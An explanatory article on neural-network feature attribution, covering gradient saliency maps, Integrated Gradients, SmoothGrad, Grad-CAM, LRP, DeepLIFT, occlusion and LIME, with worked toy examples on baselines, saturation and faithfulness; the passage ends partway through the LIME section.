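# Saliency maps, attribution and feature importance: tools for finding which inputs a neural network relies on

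## What does it mean for an input feature to be influential?

Feature attribution is a family of techniques for estimating how much each part of a model's input influenced the output. Researchers developed most of them for neural networks, programs that turn one list of numbers into another through many layers of simple arithmetic. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the multipliers (often billions of them) that training tunes on examples. Nobody writes down the rule a trained network follows, and reading the weights one by one does not reveal it. A hospital can know that its network rates an X-ray as very likely to show pneumonia without knowing whether the network based that rating on the lungs or on a mark the scanner left in the corner.

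We can treat a network as a function *f* that takes a list of numbers *x* = (*x*₁, …, *x*_d) and returns one score, *f*(*x*). Most networks return several scores, such as one for each kind of object that an image classifier can name, but each attribution covers only one of them. An attribution is a list of numbers, one for each input feature. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe the user as asking which features mattered, and by how much.

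An input feature is whatever unit receives a score. In a table it is usually a column, such as age or income. In an image it can be a pixel or a patch of pixels, and in a text it can be a word, a sentence, a whole document or a token (the word or piece of a word that a language model handles as one unit). Bau (2024) points out in *Salience Maps* that a single pixel means very little by itself, unlike a column such as heart rate. Scores for pixels cannot be compared with scores for patches, or scores for tokens with scores for words, unless the analyst states how the smaller units combine into the larger ones.

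A saliency map shows the attribution for an image as a heatmap over its pixels. In *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025) ran nine popular methods on one photograph that a network had to classify as a bird, and got nine maps that differ a good deal. Some of that disagreement arises because "influence" has more than one meaning, and these meanings can give different results even in a model small enough to work through by hand.

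### A credit score with three inputs

Rousseeuw (2024), in *Explainable Linear and Generalized Linear Models by the Predictions Plot*, asks whether it is really easy, even in ordinary linear regression, to see which terms have the largest effect or why one case comes out unusually high. He thought it hard enough to design a new kind of plot for the job. An invented lender shows the difficulty. It scores applicants with the formula

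score = 500 + 2 × income − 30 × missed payments + 4 × years at address,

with income in thousands of dollars and missed payments counted over the last two years. One applicant earns $90,000, has missed one payment and moved house three years ago.

| Feature | Weight | This applicant | Average applicant | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income ($ thousands) | +2 | 90 | 50 | +80 |
| Missed payments | −30 | 1 | 0.8 | −6 |
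| Years at address | +4 | 3 | 8 | −20 |

The weight measures sensitivity: how far the score moves when the feature goes up by one unit. By that measure missed payments come first, years at address second and income last. The contribution is the weight times the feature's distance from the average, which is also the formula that the textbook chapter *Shapley Values* gives for linear models. It puts the features in exactly the opposite order. This applicant scores 662, the average applicant scores 608, and the three contributions add up to the difference of 54. (Researchers call this adding-up property completeness.)

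Both rankings are valid, and which one to use depends on whether someone wants to know what a change would do (sensitivity) or why this score is 54 points above the average (contribution). The two can also have opposite signs. An applicant with no missed payments gets a contribution of +24 from that column, but more missed payments would lower the score.

Raw weights depend on units, which is a good reason not to compare them across columns. If the lender recorded income in dollars, the weight would shrink from 2 to 0.002 while the contribution stayed at +80. But the reversal can also occur when the units match. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two investments, one that returns $1.05 per dollar after ten years and one that returns $10 per dollar. An extra dollar would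 earn more in the second, but if the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first supplies $105,000 of the final $115,000.

The contributions also depend on the baseline, the reference input that stands for "nothing in particular about this feature". The table uses the average applicant as the baseline. With a baseline of zero, the contributions are +180 for income, −30 for missed payments and +12 for years at address. Years at address contributed −20 in the table. Three years at one address is below the average but above zero, so the sign depends on which baseline the lender chooses.

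### What changes in a neural network

In a linear model, the slope is the same everywhere, and one multiplication turns a sensitivity into a contribution. A neural network's layers contain nonlinear functions, so the effect of a small change depends on the input's current value. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with one feature and the function *f*(*x*) = 1 − e^(−5*x*). As *x* goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to about 0.993, and all of that increase comes from the only feature. But the curve is nearly flat at *x* = 1, with a slope of only about 0.034, so using the slope there to measure influence would suggest that the feature hardly matters.

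This happens in working classifiers too. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* (2017) describes a network that correctly labelled a photograph "fireboat". Small changes to the photograph barely changed the network's output, and the gradients (the slopes of the output with respect to each pixel) highlighted seemingly irrelevant pixels below a bridge. Yasin et al. (2024), in *Is Saliency Really Captured by Gradient?*, argue from their experiments that sensitivity is different from importance, and that gradients do not necessarily identify the features responsible for a prediction.

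Features in a network also act jointly. Suppose *f* = *x*₁ × *x*₂ and both inputs are 1, so the output is 1. Setting either input to zero lowers the output by 1, so the two drops add up to 2, more than the original output. A method that satisfies completeness must divide the output of 1 between the features, and Sarpong and Commey show that two standard methods give each feature one half when the baseline is (0, 0). With a baseline of (1, 0), one of those methods gives the first feature 0 and the second 1, because only the second differs from its baseline value.

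This small example illustrates a general result. Ancona and colleagues examined five attribution methods and proved that their scores correctly predict the effect of removing any group of features only if the model behaves linearly, in which case all five methods agree. One number per feature cannot capture what features do together. The same researchers found that the five methods gave equivalent answers for a very shallow network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The network was practically linear, with each word counting more or less independently of its neighbours. The gap between the meanings of "influence" therefore grows with how much the network's response to one feature depends on the rest.

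### Three choices behind any claim of influence

A claim that a feature influenced a model is incomplete until someone settles which output it concerns, what it means for the feature to be absent, and whether it covers one case or all of them. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found that 26 existing methods amount to different settings of a few such choices. (Their own list counts the scope of the claim as part of the choice of output, and adds the rule for condensing many removals into one number per feature.)

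Analysts can measure a feature's influence on the decision instead of the raw score. Suppose the lender approves anyone who scores 600 or more. Resetting this applicant's income to the average lowers the score to 582, so the lender would refuse the loan. Resetting either of the other two features to its average raises the score, so the approval stands. All three features influence the score, but only income changes the decision when reset on its own. Analysts can also measure influence on the loss, which measures how wrong a prediction is. A scanner mark that pushes a healthy patient's X-ray towards "pneumonia" increases both the pneumonia score and the loss.

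Removing a feature is difficult because most networks need every input to run. The income column cannot be left blank, and an image cannot have a hole in it, so something has to replace the missing values. Covert and colleagues list more than a dozen ways to do this, including zeros, a default such as grey pixels, a blurred copy of the image, values taken from other cases in the data, values that a second model generates to fit the surroundings, and separate models trained without the feature. None of these is neutral. With an all-black baseline, a black pixel does not change, so many methods must give it a score of zero even if its being black matters to the prediction. Blurring removes fine detail but leaves large shapes such as mountains in place. Values taken from other cases can produce combinations that never occur in reality. These inputs are off-distribution, meaning they are unlike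 anything in the training data, so the model's response to them may mean little.

Even a sensible filler value for a removed feature implies a comparison with some reference, and changing the reference can change which features seem influential. *Shapley Values* describes a model that gave a penguin a 0.21 probability of being female, against an average of 0.51 for all the penguins in the data. When the reference included penguins of every species, bill length raised this probability the most, while several other features lowered it. When the reference included only other Adélie penguins, the same species as this one, body weight became the reason for the low probability, although the model, the penguin and the prediction were unchanged.

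The last choice is between local importance, which is influence on one output, and global importance, which is influence over a whole dataset. (Ancona and colleagues use "local" and "global" for sensitivity and contribution, so older papers need some care.) Averaging local contributions doesn't give global importance. In the credit example, each contribution measures a distance from the mean, so the contributions of any column average to exactly zero over all applicants. A global measure has to ignore the signs or use a different quantity, commonly the drop in the model's accuracy over the dataset when it loses the feature. Local and global importance can differ sharply when a feature records a rare event. If hardly anybody misses six payments, a column for missed payments may have modest global importance and still lower one applicant's score by 156 points.

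### Influence on the model and causes in the world

All of this concerns the model. No standard attribution method supports conclusions about the underlying phenomenon, such as credit or disease, without strong further assumptions about how the data were generated. Sarpong and Commey report that published applied papers draw such conclusions, for instance by treating the feature with the higher score as more important for the phenomenon itself.

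*Counterfactual explainability and analysis of variance* (2024) gives the example of a weather model whose forecast is read out by a television presenter. The two forecasts are identical, but only the model can forecast the weather. A network trained to predict tomorrow's rain from both forecasts could put all its weight on the presenter's without losing accuracy. A correct attribution would then give the presenter full credit, which would accurately describe the network but be useless for understanding the weather.

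Likewise, each year at an address raises the lender's score by 4 points, but staying put may have no effect on a person's ability to repay. The column could be a proxy for age or home ownership. A model with no column for race can also treat racial groups differently by using a column that correlates with race, such as postcode. An attribution score of zero for race is then accurate about the model's inputs, but a regulator can't conclude from it that the model treats racial groups alike.

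### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

An attribution can also be wrong about the model itself. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities that many earlier papers had conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either quality without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive but false explanation of how the model reached it. They think this may be the worst outcome, and this seems right, since an explanation that looked odd would at least have made the judge cautious.

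People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg remark that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not have needed the explanation. A saliency map that highlights a bird but not the branches looks right because a person would look at the bird, but the network may have relied on the branches.

An explanation can also help people make better decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the highlighted words, and their results would improve, even though the highlights had no connection with the model's reasoning. A November 2026 thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, still calls faithfulness an open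 validation problem, because researchers can only test it through indirect measures whose results vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg doubted that anyone would ever find perfect faithfulness, and advised researchers to ask instead how faithful a method is for a given model, task and kind of input.

### Who asks, and what they can see

How a person can measure a feature's influence depends on their access to the network. Someone who has the weights can calculate gradients, which give a slope for every input feature at once. Someone who can see only the outputs, for example through a company's website, can still change the input and see how the score changes. Bau Lab's *Week 7* describes the simplest version for text, which is to remove each token in turn and run the model again. This takes one run per token. *Week 7* adds that covering every location of an image in turn takes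 hundreds of runs.

For the lender's formula, access to outputs is as useful as access to weights, because four queries recover the whole formula. The investigator queries one applicant, then raises each of that applicant's columns by one unit, one at a time. No such shortcut exists for a network whose slopes change with the input. Neither kind of access gives the investigator the average applicant, which requires data. Without data, the investigator has to choose another baseline and defend it.

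People want attributions for different reasons. Developers use them to debug. *Building Bridges, Not Walls* (2025) lists choosing features, spotting spurious correlations and justifying predictions to win users' trust, though a merely plausible explanation would serve that last purpose just as well. Auditors want to verify a claim about someone else's model, and the claim usually covers every case, so local scores for a few applicants can't establish it. A rejected loan applicant mostly wants to know what to do next, and contributions are a poor guide to that. The missed payment lowered the score of the applicant in the table by only 6 points relative to the average, but without it the score would have been 30 points higher.

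## How do gradient methods trace an output back to its inputs?

Gradient methods reuse a calculation from training that finds how a tiny change in each weight would alter the network's error. An analyst can keep the weights fixed and run the same calculation on the input instead, which gives one slope for every pixel, word or column. Researchers published most of the well-known gradient methods between 2013 and 2017, usually to fix a fault in an earlier one.

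A network with two inputs is enough to follow the calculation. This one, network A, comes from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*:

A(*x*₁, *x*₂) = ReLU(ReLU(*x*₁) − 1 − ReLU(*x*₂))

ReLU (rectified linear unit) is a nonlinear function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In the forward pass, which computes the output from the input (3, 1), the inner ReLUs return 3 and 1, the sum in the middle is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, and the output is 1.

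The backward pass starts at the output and works back to the inputs, multiplying slopes according to the chain rule. The outer ReLU received a positive number, so its slope is 1. The middle sum has a slope of +1 for its first term and −1 for its last. Both inner ReLUs received positive numbers, so their slopes are also 1. The gradient is therefore (1, −1), so a small increase in *x*₁ raises the output and an equal increase in *x*₂ lowers it by the same amount. A large network has a vast number of routes from input to output, but one backward pass covers them all, however many input features there are.

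### The plain gradient map

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used this gradient to draw saliency maps for a network that sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. They reasoned from the linear case, in which the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any one photograph *I*₀ a linear function approximates its score for a class *c*:

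*S*_c(*I*) ≈ *w*·*I* + *b*, where *w* = ∂*S*_c/∂*I* at *I*₀.

The map shows the absolute value of the slope *w* at each pixel. A pixel in a colour image has three slopes (red, green and blue), and the map uses the largest absolute value. The method uses the raw class score because a class's probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall.

Bright pixels in such a map are those where a small change would move the score the most. Simonyan and colleagues expected these pixels to lie on the object, and used them to locate objects in a 2013 contest. They used the brightest and dimmest parts of each map to make a first estimate of the colours of the object and the background. A segmentation program then divided the photograph by colour, and they drew a box around the largest region assigned to the object. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, but their network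 had no information about where objects were. This suggests that bright pixels tend to lie on objects, though the colour segmentation also contributed to the result. An object's position is also only indirect evidence of what influenced the network.

Taking the absolute value also hides the direction of each input's effect. In network A, both inputs get a score of 1, even though one raises the output and the other lowers it.

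### Saturation and the path integral

A gradient can miss an important feature, as the earlier curve *f*(*x*) = 1 − e^(−5*x*) showed. At *x* = 1 the output has risen by 0.993, but the slope, 5e^(−5*x*), is only 0.034. Sundararajan and colleagues give a more extreme example, *f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*). The output rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays there, so the gradient at *x* = 2 is zero.

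A network's score for a class can level off before an input reaches its full value, which researchers call saturation. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) show this in Inception V4, an image classifier, in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*. They brightened an image step by step from black to its normal appearance and plotted the score for the correct class. The score rose while the image was still dim, then levelled off. The gradient at normal brightness therefore reflects only the flat part of the curve.

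Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, adds up the slopes along the whole way from a baseline *x*′ to the input *x*. Take the straight line *x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′), with *α* running from 0 to 1. By the chain rule, the output changes along this line at a rate equal to the sum, over all features, of each feature's slope times (*x*_i − *x*′_i). Integrating that rate from 0 to 1 gives the total change in output, *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), and it splits into one term per feature:

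IG_i = (*x*_i − *x*′_i) × ∫₀¹ [∂*f*/∂*x*_i at *x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′)] d*α*

The formula divides up the total, so completeness needs no separate proof. For the saturated curve with a baseline of 0, the integral of 5e^(−5*α*) from 0 to 1 is 1 − e^(−5), or about 0.993, so the feature now gets credit for the full change in output.

In practice a computer averages the gradient at a number of evenly spaced points. The same curve shows how many it takes, when the last point is the input itself:

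| Gradients averaged | Attribution | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.034 | 97% |
| 5 | 0.578 | 42% |
| 20 | 0.874 | 12% |
| 50 | 0.944 | 5% |
| 300 | 0.985 | 1% |

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to estimate the integral within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. By completeness, the scores should add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), so if they don't, the analyst adds more points.

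Because the scores add up, researchers can also total them for groups of inputs. For a network that predicted whether a molecule would act on a given target, pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of one molecule's score and all other pairs contributed −3%. In another version of that network, several atoms received identical scores although they had different neighbours. Sundararajan and colleagues traced this to a flaw in the architecture, which made atoms of the same type with the same kinds of bonds contribute identically.

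### What the axioms settle

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, point out that completeness alone doesn't determine the scores, because one prediction can be divided among many features in infinitely many ways. Sundararajan and colleagues narrowed the choice with axioms, properties that they thought any reasonable method should have. They used axioms because every empirical test they could think of failed to separate the method's mistakes from the model's.

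The first axiom, sensitivity, requires that if an input and the baseline differ in exactly one feature and produce different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score. Plain gradients violate this axiom when the function is flat at the input, because the gradient there is zero. A related axiom requires a score of zero for any feature the function does not depend on.

Implementation invariance requires that two networks with the same output for every possible input get the same attributions. Network A has such a twin:

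B(*x*₁, *x*₂) = ReLU(ReLU(*x*₁ − 1) − ReLU(*x*₂))

The two networks differ only in where they subtract the 1. When *x*₁ is at least 1, the subtraction gives the same result in both, and when it is smaller, both output 0. Training could produce either one, depending on how it started. Gradients depend only on the function, so Integrated Gradients gives both networks the same scores. Along the line from (0, 0) to (3, 1), both output 0 for the first half and have the gradient (1, −1) for the second half. The scores are 3 × ½ = 1.5 for *x*₁ and 1 × −½ = −0.5 for *x*₂, which add up to the output of 1.

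If a method must also satisfy linearity (the attribution for a weighted sum of two networks is the weighted sum of their attributions), it has to integrate gradients along some path. Among single paths, only the straight line always gives equal scores to two features that play identical roles and have equal values in both the input and the baseline. This is the formal argument for Integrated Gradients, which uses the straight line.

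The theorem does not cover methods that average over several paths. Suppose *f* is the smaller of *x*₁ and *x*₂, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Along the straight line from baseline to input, *x*₁ is always the smaller, so Integrated Gradients gives it all the credit. If the path raises *x*₁ first and then *x*₂, the output changes only while *x*₂ rises, so *x*₂ gets all the credit. Averaging over the two possible orders gives each input half the credit, which is its Shapley value. The Shapley value satisfies all the same axioms, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

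In their 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey conclude that the two endpoints determine the total attribution, while the path between them determines how it is divided among the features. They note that several different sets of axioms single out the straight path, which strengthens the case for it. But each of these proofs considers only methods of a kind specified in advance.

A straight line through pixel space also passes through unrealistic images, where training did not constrain the network's gradients. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) traced part of the speckle in these maps to large gradients on irrelevant pixels along the line. They proposed a path that adapts to the gradients. It preserves completeness, but Sarpong and Commey point out that it no longer guarantees equal attribution to features with equal roles.

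### How the baseline changes the answer

The baseline matters at least as much as the path. For the saturated curve at *x* = 1, the attribution is 0.993 with a baseline of 0, 0.075 with a baseline of 0.5, and 0 with a baseline of 1. All three are correct, because each equals the change in output from its baseline.

People usually want the baseline to mean "this feature is absent", but few values mean that. Sturmfels and colleagues imagine a medical model that takes blood sugar as an input, with zero as the baseline. A patient with a blood sugar of zero would be dying, and a good model would predict this, but the method would assign no importance to blood sugar because its value equals the baseline. For the same reason, with a black baseline, the map for a real photograph of a killer whale left out the black parts of the whale. A baseline of another constant colour makes the map leave out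 parts of that colour instead.

They compared several alternatives for images:

- The valid image farthest from the input in pixel values leaves no pixel unchanged. But it carries a lot of information about the original, so it hardly stands for absence.
- A blurred copy looks more like missing information to a person. It favours fine detail, because a pixel that resembles its neighbours barely changes when the image blurs.
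- Random noise has no preferred colour, though some noisy pixels will match the input by chance and get no credit.
- Averaging over many baselines drawn from the training data, a method called expected gradients, avoids these gaps. It converges more slowly for the same number of gradients.

Averaging attributions over many baselines can give a different result from using the average baseline. If baselines for the saturated curve are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average attribution is about 0.19, while their midpoint, 0.5, gives 0.075. In a linear model, the two results would be the same.

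Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline with a score near zero and no trace of any object. The second condition is needed because a photograph of a microscope can be altered imperceptibly until its score for "elephant" is zero, while still showing a microscope. For text, they set every word's vector (the list of numbers that represents the word inside the network) to zero. No real sentence has that form, but they argue that training tends to shrink the vectors of unimportant words towards zero. A network trained with a marker for missing features would have a more natural baseline, but many networks have no such marker. Sturmfels and colleagues compared several baselines without naming a best one, so an auditor can't check a path attribution unless its baseline is reported.

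### Cleaner maps: gradient times input and SmoothGrad

Plain gradient maps look speckled, and several methods began as attempts to clean them up. Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the feature's value, which sharpens the picture. Sarpong and Commey observe that this is the same as Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline and a single step. It therefore does not help when the curve is flat at the input (the first row of the table of steps).

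*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) warns that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph itself, because multiplying the gradient by an image with a crisp edge can produce that edge in the map even if the gradient has none. Black objects can also disappear from the map, as they do with a black baseline, because a pixel with value 0 always scores zero.

Two other clean-up methods change the backward pass itself. Ordinary backpropagation lets a signal through a ReLU if the ReLU received a positive number on the forward pass. Deconvolutional networks let it through if the backward signal is positive, and guided backpropagation requires both. The maps are crisp, but Wang and colleagues note that neither method can show a negative influence. In network A, the backward signal to *x*₂ is −1, so both methods block it and *x*₂ scores zero, even though raising *x*₂ lowers the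 output. In later randomization tests, guided backpropagation produced much the same map after the network's weights had been scrambled.

Smilkov and colleagues looked for the cause of the speckle. They changed one photograph so slightly that nobody could see the difference, and watched the slopes for a single pixel along the way. The slopes swung sharply, while the network's classification stayed correct throughout. If the slope at one exact image is partly an accident, an average over its neighbourhood should be more meaningful. SmoothGrad therefore adds random noise to the image *n* times and averages the *n* gradient maps:

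SmoothGrad(*x*) = (1/*n*) × Σ gradient at (*x* + noise).

Noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and the maps changed little beyond 50 copies. Using 50 copies takes roughly 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient. In a random sample of 200 images, the researchers judged the method's maps more coherent than those of plain gradients or Integrated Gradients. This is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness, and they acknowledge that the speckle might accurately reflect how the network decides.

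Sarpong and Commey describe the signed average more exactly, as the true gradient of a version of the network blurred with the same noise. This no longer holds if the analyst takes absolute values before averaging, as many do. Blurring does little to reduce saturation. On the curve 1 − e^(−5*x*) at *x* = 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 raises the expected gradient from 0.034 to only about 0.056.

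The colour scale also affects how the map looks. A few pixels have gradients so much larger than the rest that the map can come out almost entirely black unless the highest values are capped. Smilkov and colleagues capped values at the 99th percentile.

### Grad-CAM and the question of which class

Another weakness of some pixel maps is that they can look nearly the same whichever class the analyst asks about. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) shows a photograph of a cat and a dog for which guided backpropagation gave almost identical maps for the two animals. An older method, class activation mapping (CAM), did separate classes, but it worked only for networks with one particular final stage. Using it on other networks meant rebuilding and retraining them, which made them less accurate.

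Grad-CAM stops the backward pass partway, at the last convolutional layer. This layer consists of many small grids called feature maps, each of which responds to some visual pattern and still records roughly where in the image the pattern occurred. The method has three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of every feature map, and average it over each map. The average, *α*_k, is the weight of map *k*.
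2. Multiply each feature map *A*_k by its weight and add the maps together.
3. Apply ReLU to the sum, which keeps only the cells that speak for the class.

The result is coarse. In VGG-16, a standard image network of the time, the grid has 14 × 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels of a 224 × 224 image. Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the enlarged grid by a guided-backpropagation map to recover detail, but this also brings back that method's problems.

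In a localization test for the network's top-ranked class, Grad-CAM had an error rate of 56.5%, compared with 57.2% for CAM and 61.1% for the plain gradient map, again combined with colour segmentation. CAM did slightly better when the test allowed five guesses. As in the 2013 contest, these figures measure how well a map finds objects.

The averaging in step 1 can misplace influence. Suppose a feature map has the value 2 in both its left and right cells, and the class score has a gradient of +3 on the left and −1 on the right. Multiplying cell by cell gives contributions of +6 and −2. Grad-CAM first averages the gradients to 1, so it shows +2 in both cells and presents the right cell's evidence against the class as evidence for it. A later variant, HiResCAM, skips the averaging for this reason. Sarpong and Commey add that maps of this family generally do not satisfy completeness for pixels,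 because they score an inner layer and then stretch the result over the image.

### DeepLIFT and relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) predates Integrated Gradients. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) proposed it in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* to break a prediction down into contributions from single pixels, whereas a gradient map shows only sensitivity. LRP treats the output score as relevance and passes it back layer by layer. The relevance in each layer should add up to the original score, a principle that *What is relevant in a text document?* calls layer-wise conservation. Positive relevance counts for the class and negative relevance against it.

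The most basic rule divides each unit's relevance among the units below it in proportion to what each contributed to its input. The widely used epsilon rule adds a small number *ε* to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. In network A, the relevance at the output is 1, and the middle sum consists of 3 from *x*₁, −1 from *x*₂ and −1 from the constant, which is called a bias. Dividing the relevance in those proportions gives 3 to *x*₁, −1 to *x*₂ and −1 to the bias. The two inputs together receive 2, although the output is 1, because the bias receives the remaining −1.

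DeepLIFT, introduced in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), deals with saturation by comparing each unit's value with its value at a baseline. It first runs the baseline through the network and records the value of every unit. The backward pass then uses, at each nonlinear function, the change in the function's output from the baseline divided by the change in its input. For 1 − e^(−5*x*) at *x* = 1, with a baseline of 0, this ratio is 0.993. Integrated Gradients gives the same answer, but DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass.

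The ratio also avoids sudden jumps. For example, ReLU(*x* − 10) outputs 0 at *x* = 9.9 and 0.1 at *x* = 10.1. Between these two points, gradient times input jumps from 0 to 10.1, while DeepLIFT with a zero baseline rises from 0 to 0.1.

This version of DeepLIFT uses the Rescale rule. Another rule, RevealCancel, treats positive and negative contributions separately, so influences that cancel each other out can still show up. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes DeepSHAP, an extension that averages DeepLIFT over many baselines to approximate Shapley values.

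### When the methods give the same answer

Ancona and colleagues showed that LRP and DeepLIFT are closer to gradient methods than their descriptions suggest. Both amount to an ordinary backward pass in which a ratio replaces the slope at each nonlinear function. For LRP's epsilon rule, the ratio is the function's output over its input. For DeepLIFT, it is the change in output over the change in input, both measured from the baseline. LRP then multiplies the result by the feature's value, while DeepLIFT multiplies it by the feature's difference from the baseline.

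| Method | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Gradient × input | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| LRP (epsilon), biases take a share | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
| LRP (epsilon), biases take no share | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |

The epsilon rule matches gradient times input here, and Ancona and colleagues proved that it always does when ReLU is the only nonlinear function, apart from the tiny effect of *ε*. This is because ReLU's output divided by its input equals its slope, which is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative numbers. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) reached the same conclusion in a different way. Sarpong and Commey state the result only for networks without biases, but the original proof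 does not need that condition as long as biases can absorb relevance.

More of these methods agree when a ReLU network has no biases. Doubling the input then doubles the output, and the gradient is the same all along the line from zero to the input, so the output cannot saturate along that line. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline averages these identical gradients and gives the same result as gradient times input. Ancona and colleagues proved that DeepLIFT with a zero baseline equals the epsilon rule under these conditions, so all four methods give the same result. Most trained networks have biases, so in practice the methods agree only partially.

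The epsilon rule can fail with other nonlinear functions. The sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, outputs about 0.5 when its input is near zero. For an input of 0.01, the ratio of output to input is about 50, although the slope there is only 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP's scores then became concentrated on a few features and were no longer meaningful.

DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients agree on network A but not on network B. Ancona and colleagues found that the two methods' results correlated very highly in tests on image and text networks, and recommended DeepLIFT as a faster substitute for Integrated Gradients. DeepLIFT is only an approximation because the chain rule does not generally hold for average slopes. The approximation failed in networks that multiply one signal by another, where DeepLIFT can also lose completeness.

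The table also shows that DeepLIFT violates implementation invariance, as Sundararajan and colleagues argued and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) repeats. A developer could therefore change a DeepLIFT attribution by rewriting the network without changing any of its outputs. Sarpong and Commey list DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule as satisfying implementation invariance, but the twin networks are a counterexample. Whether LRP satisfies it depends on how biases are treated.

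These equivalences also depend on the architecture. Sarpong and Commey caution that the link between DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients does not automatically extend to networks with skip connections, which carry a signal past some of the layers, or to transformers, the design behind current language models. Transformers multiply signals together in their attention layers, and researchers had to add new rules to LRP before it could handle them.

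## How do masking methods measure influence?

Masking methods replace part of the input, run the model again and compare the outputs. They need no gradients, so they work on decision trees as well as neural networks. The methods differ in which features they mask together and how they turn the results into scores. They also differ in what they replace the masked features with, which can change the scores just as much.

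### Covering one part at a time

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether an image classifier was recognising objects or relying on their surroundings. They moved a grey square across each photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at every position, a method now called occlusion. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and the network's top prediction became "tennis ball". The part of an image that most strongly activates a layer can differ from the part that the classification depends on. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to text on the car, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel.

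The analyst has to choose the size of the square. A small one may leave enough of the object visible for the network to recognise it, and a large one cannot show which part of the object mattered. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) tested occlusion with a 64-pixel square that moved 8 pixels at a time, which takes 441 runs for an image of 224 × 224 pixels.

The same idea applied to words or table columns is called leave-one-out:

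score of feature *i* = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with feature *i* masked)

Masking one feature at a time fails when either of two features would be enough to produce the output. Suppose a scanner leaves a mark in each top corner of an X-ray, and a network outputs 1 ("pneumonia") if it finds at least one of them. Covering either mark alone leaves the output at 1, so both marks score zero, even though covering both lowers the output to 0. A reader would wrongly conclude from the scores that the network ignores the marks. Text often has this kind of redundancy, for instance when a film review contains both "awful" and "dreadful".

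Masking every pair of features would expose the two marks, but it would miss a group of three. An analyst who wants to rule out all such cases has to try every subset, and 20 features have more than a million subsets. Most other masking methods therefore try a sample of subsets and summarise the results.

### LIME fits a simple model to the masked inputs

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a surrogate model, a simple formula that imitates the network near one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divided a text into words and an image into super-pixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. The algorithm then has four steps:

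1. Draw random masks. Each one keeps a random number of the words or super-pixels and removes the rest (for images, by greying them out).
2. Run the network on each masked input and record the output.
3. Give each masked input a weight of exp(−*D*²/*σ*²), where *D* is its distance from the original and *σ* sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
4. Choose *K* features with Lasso, a form of regression that sets many weights to exactly zero, and then fit a weighted linear regression to those features alone.

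The *K* regression weights are the attribution. With 5,000 masks, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, but explaining one from the Inception image network took about ten minutes. They also applied LIME to a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. One of LIME's explanations gave weight to "Posting", a word that appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class.

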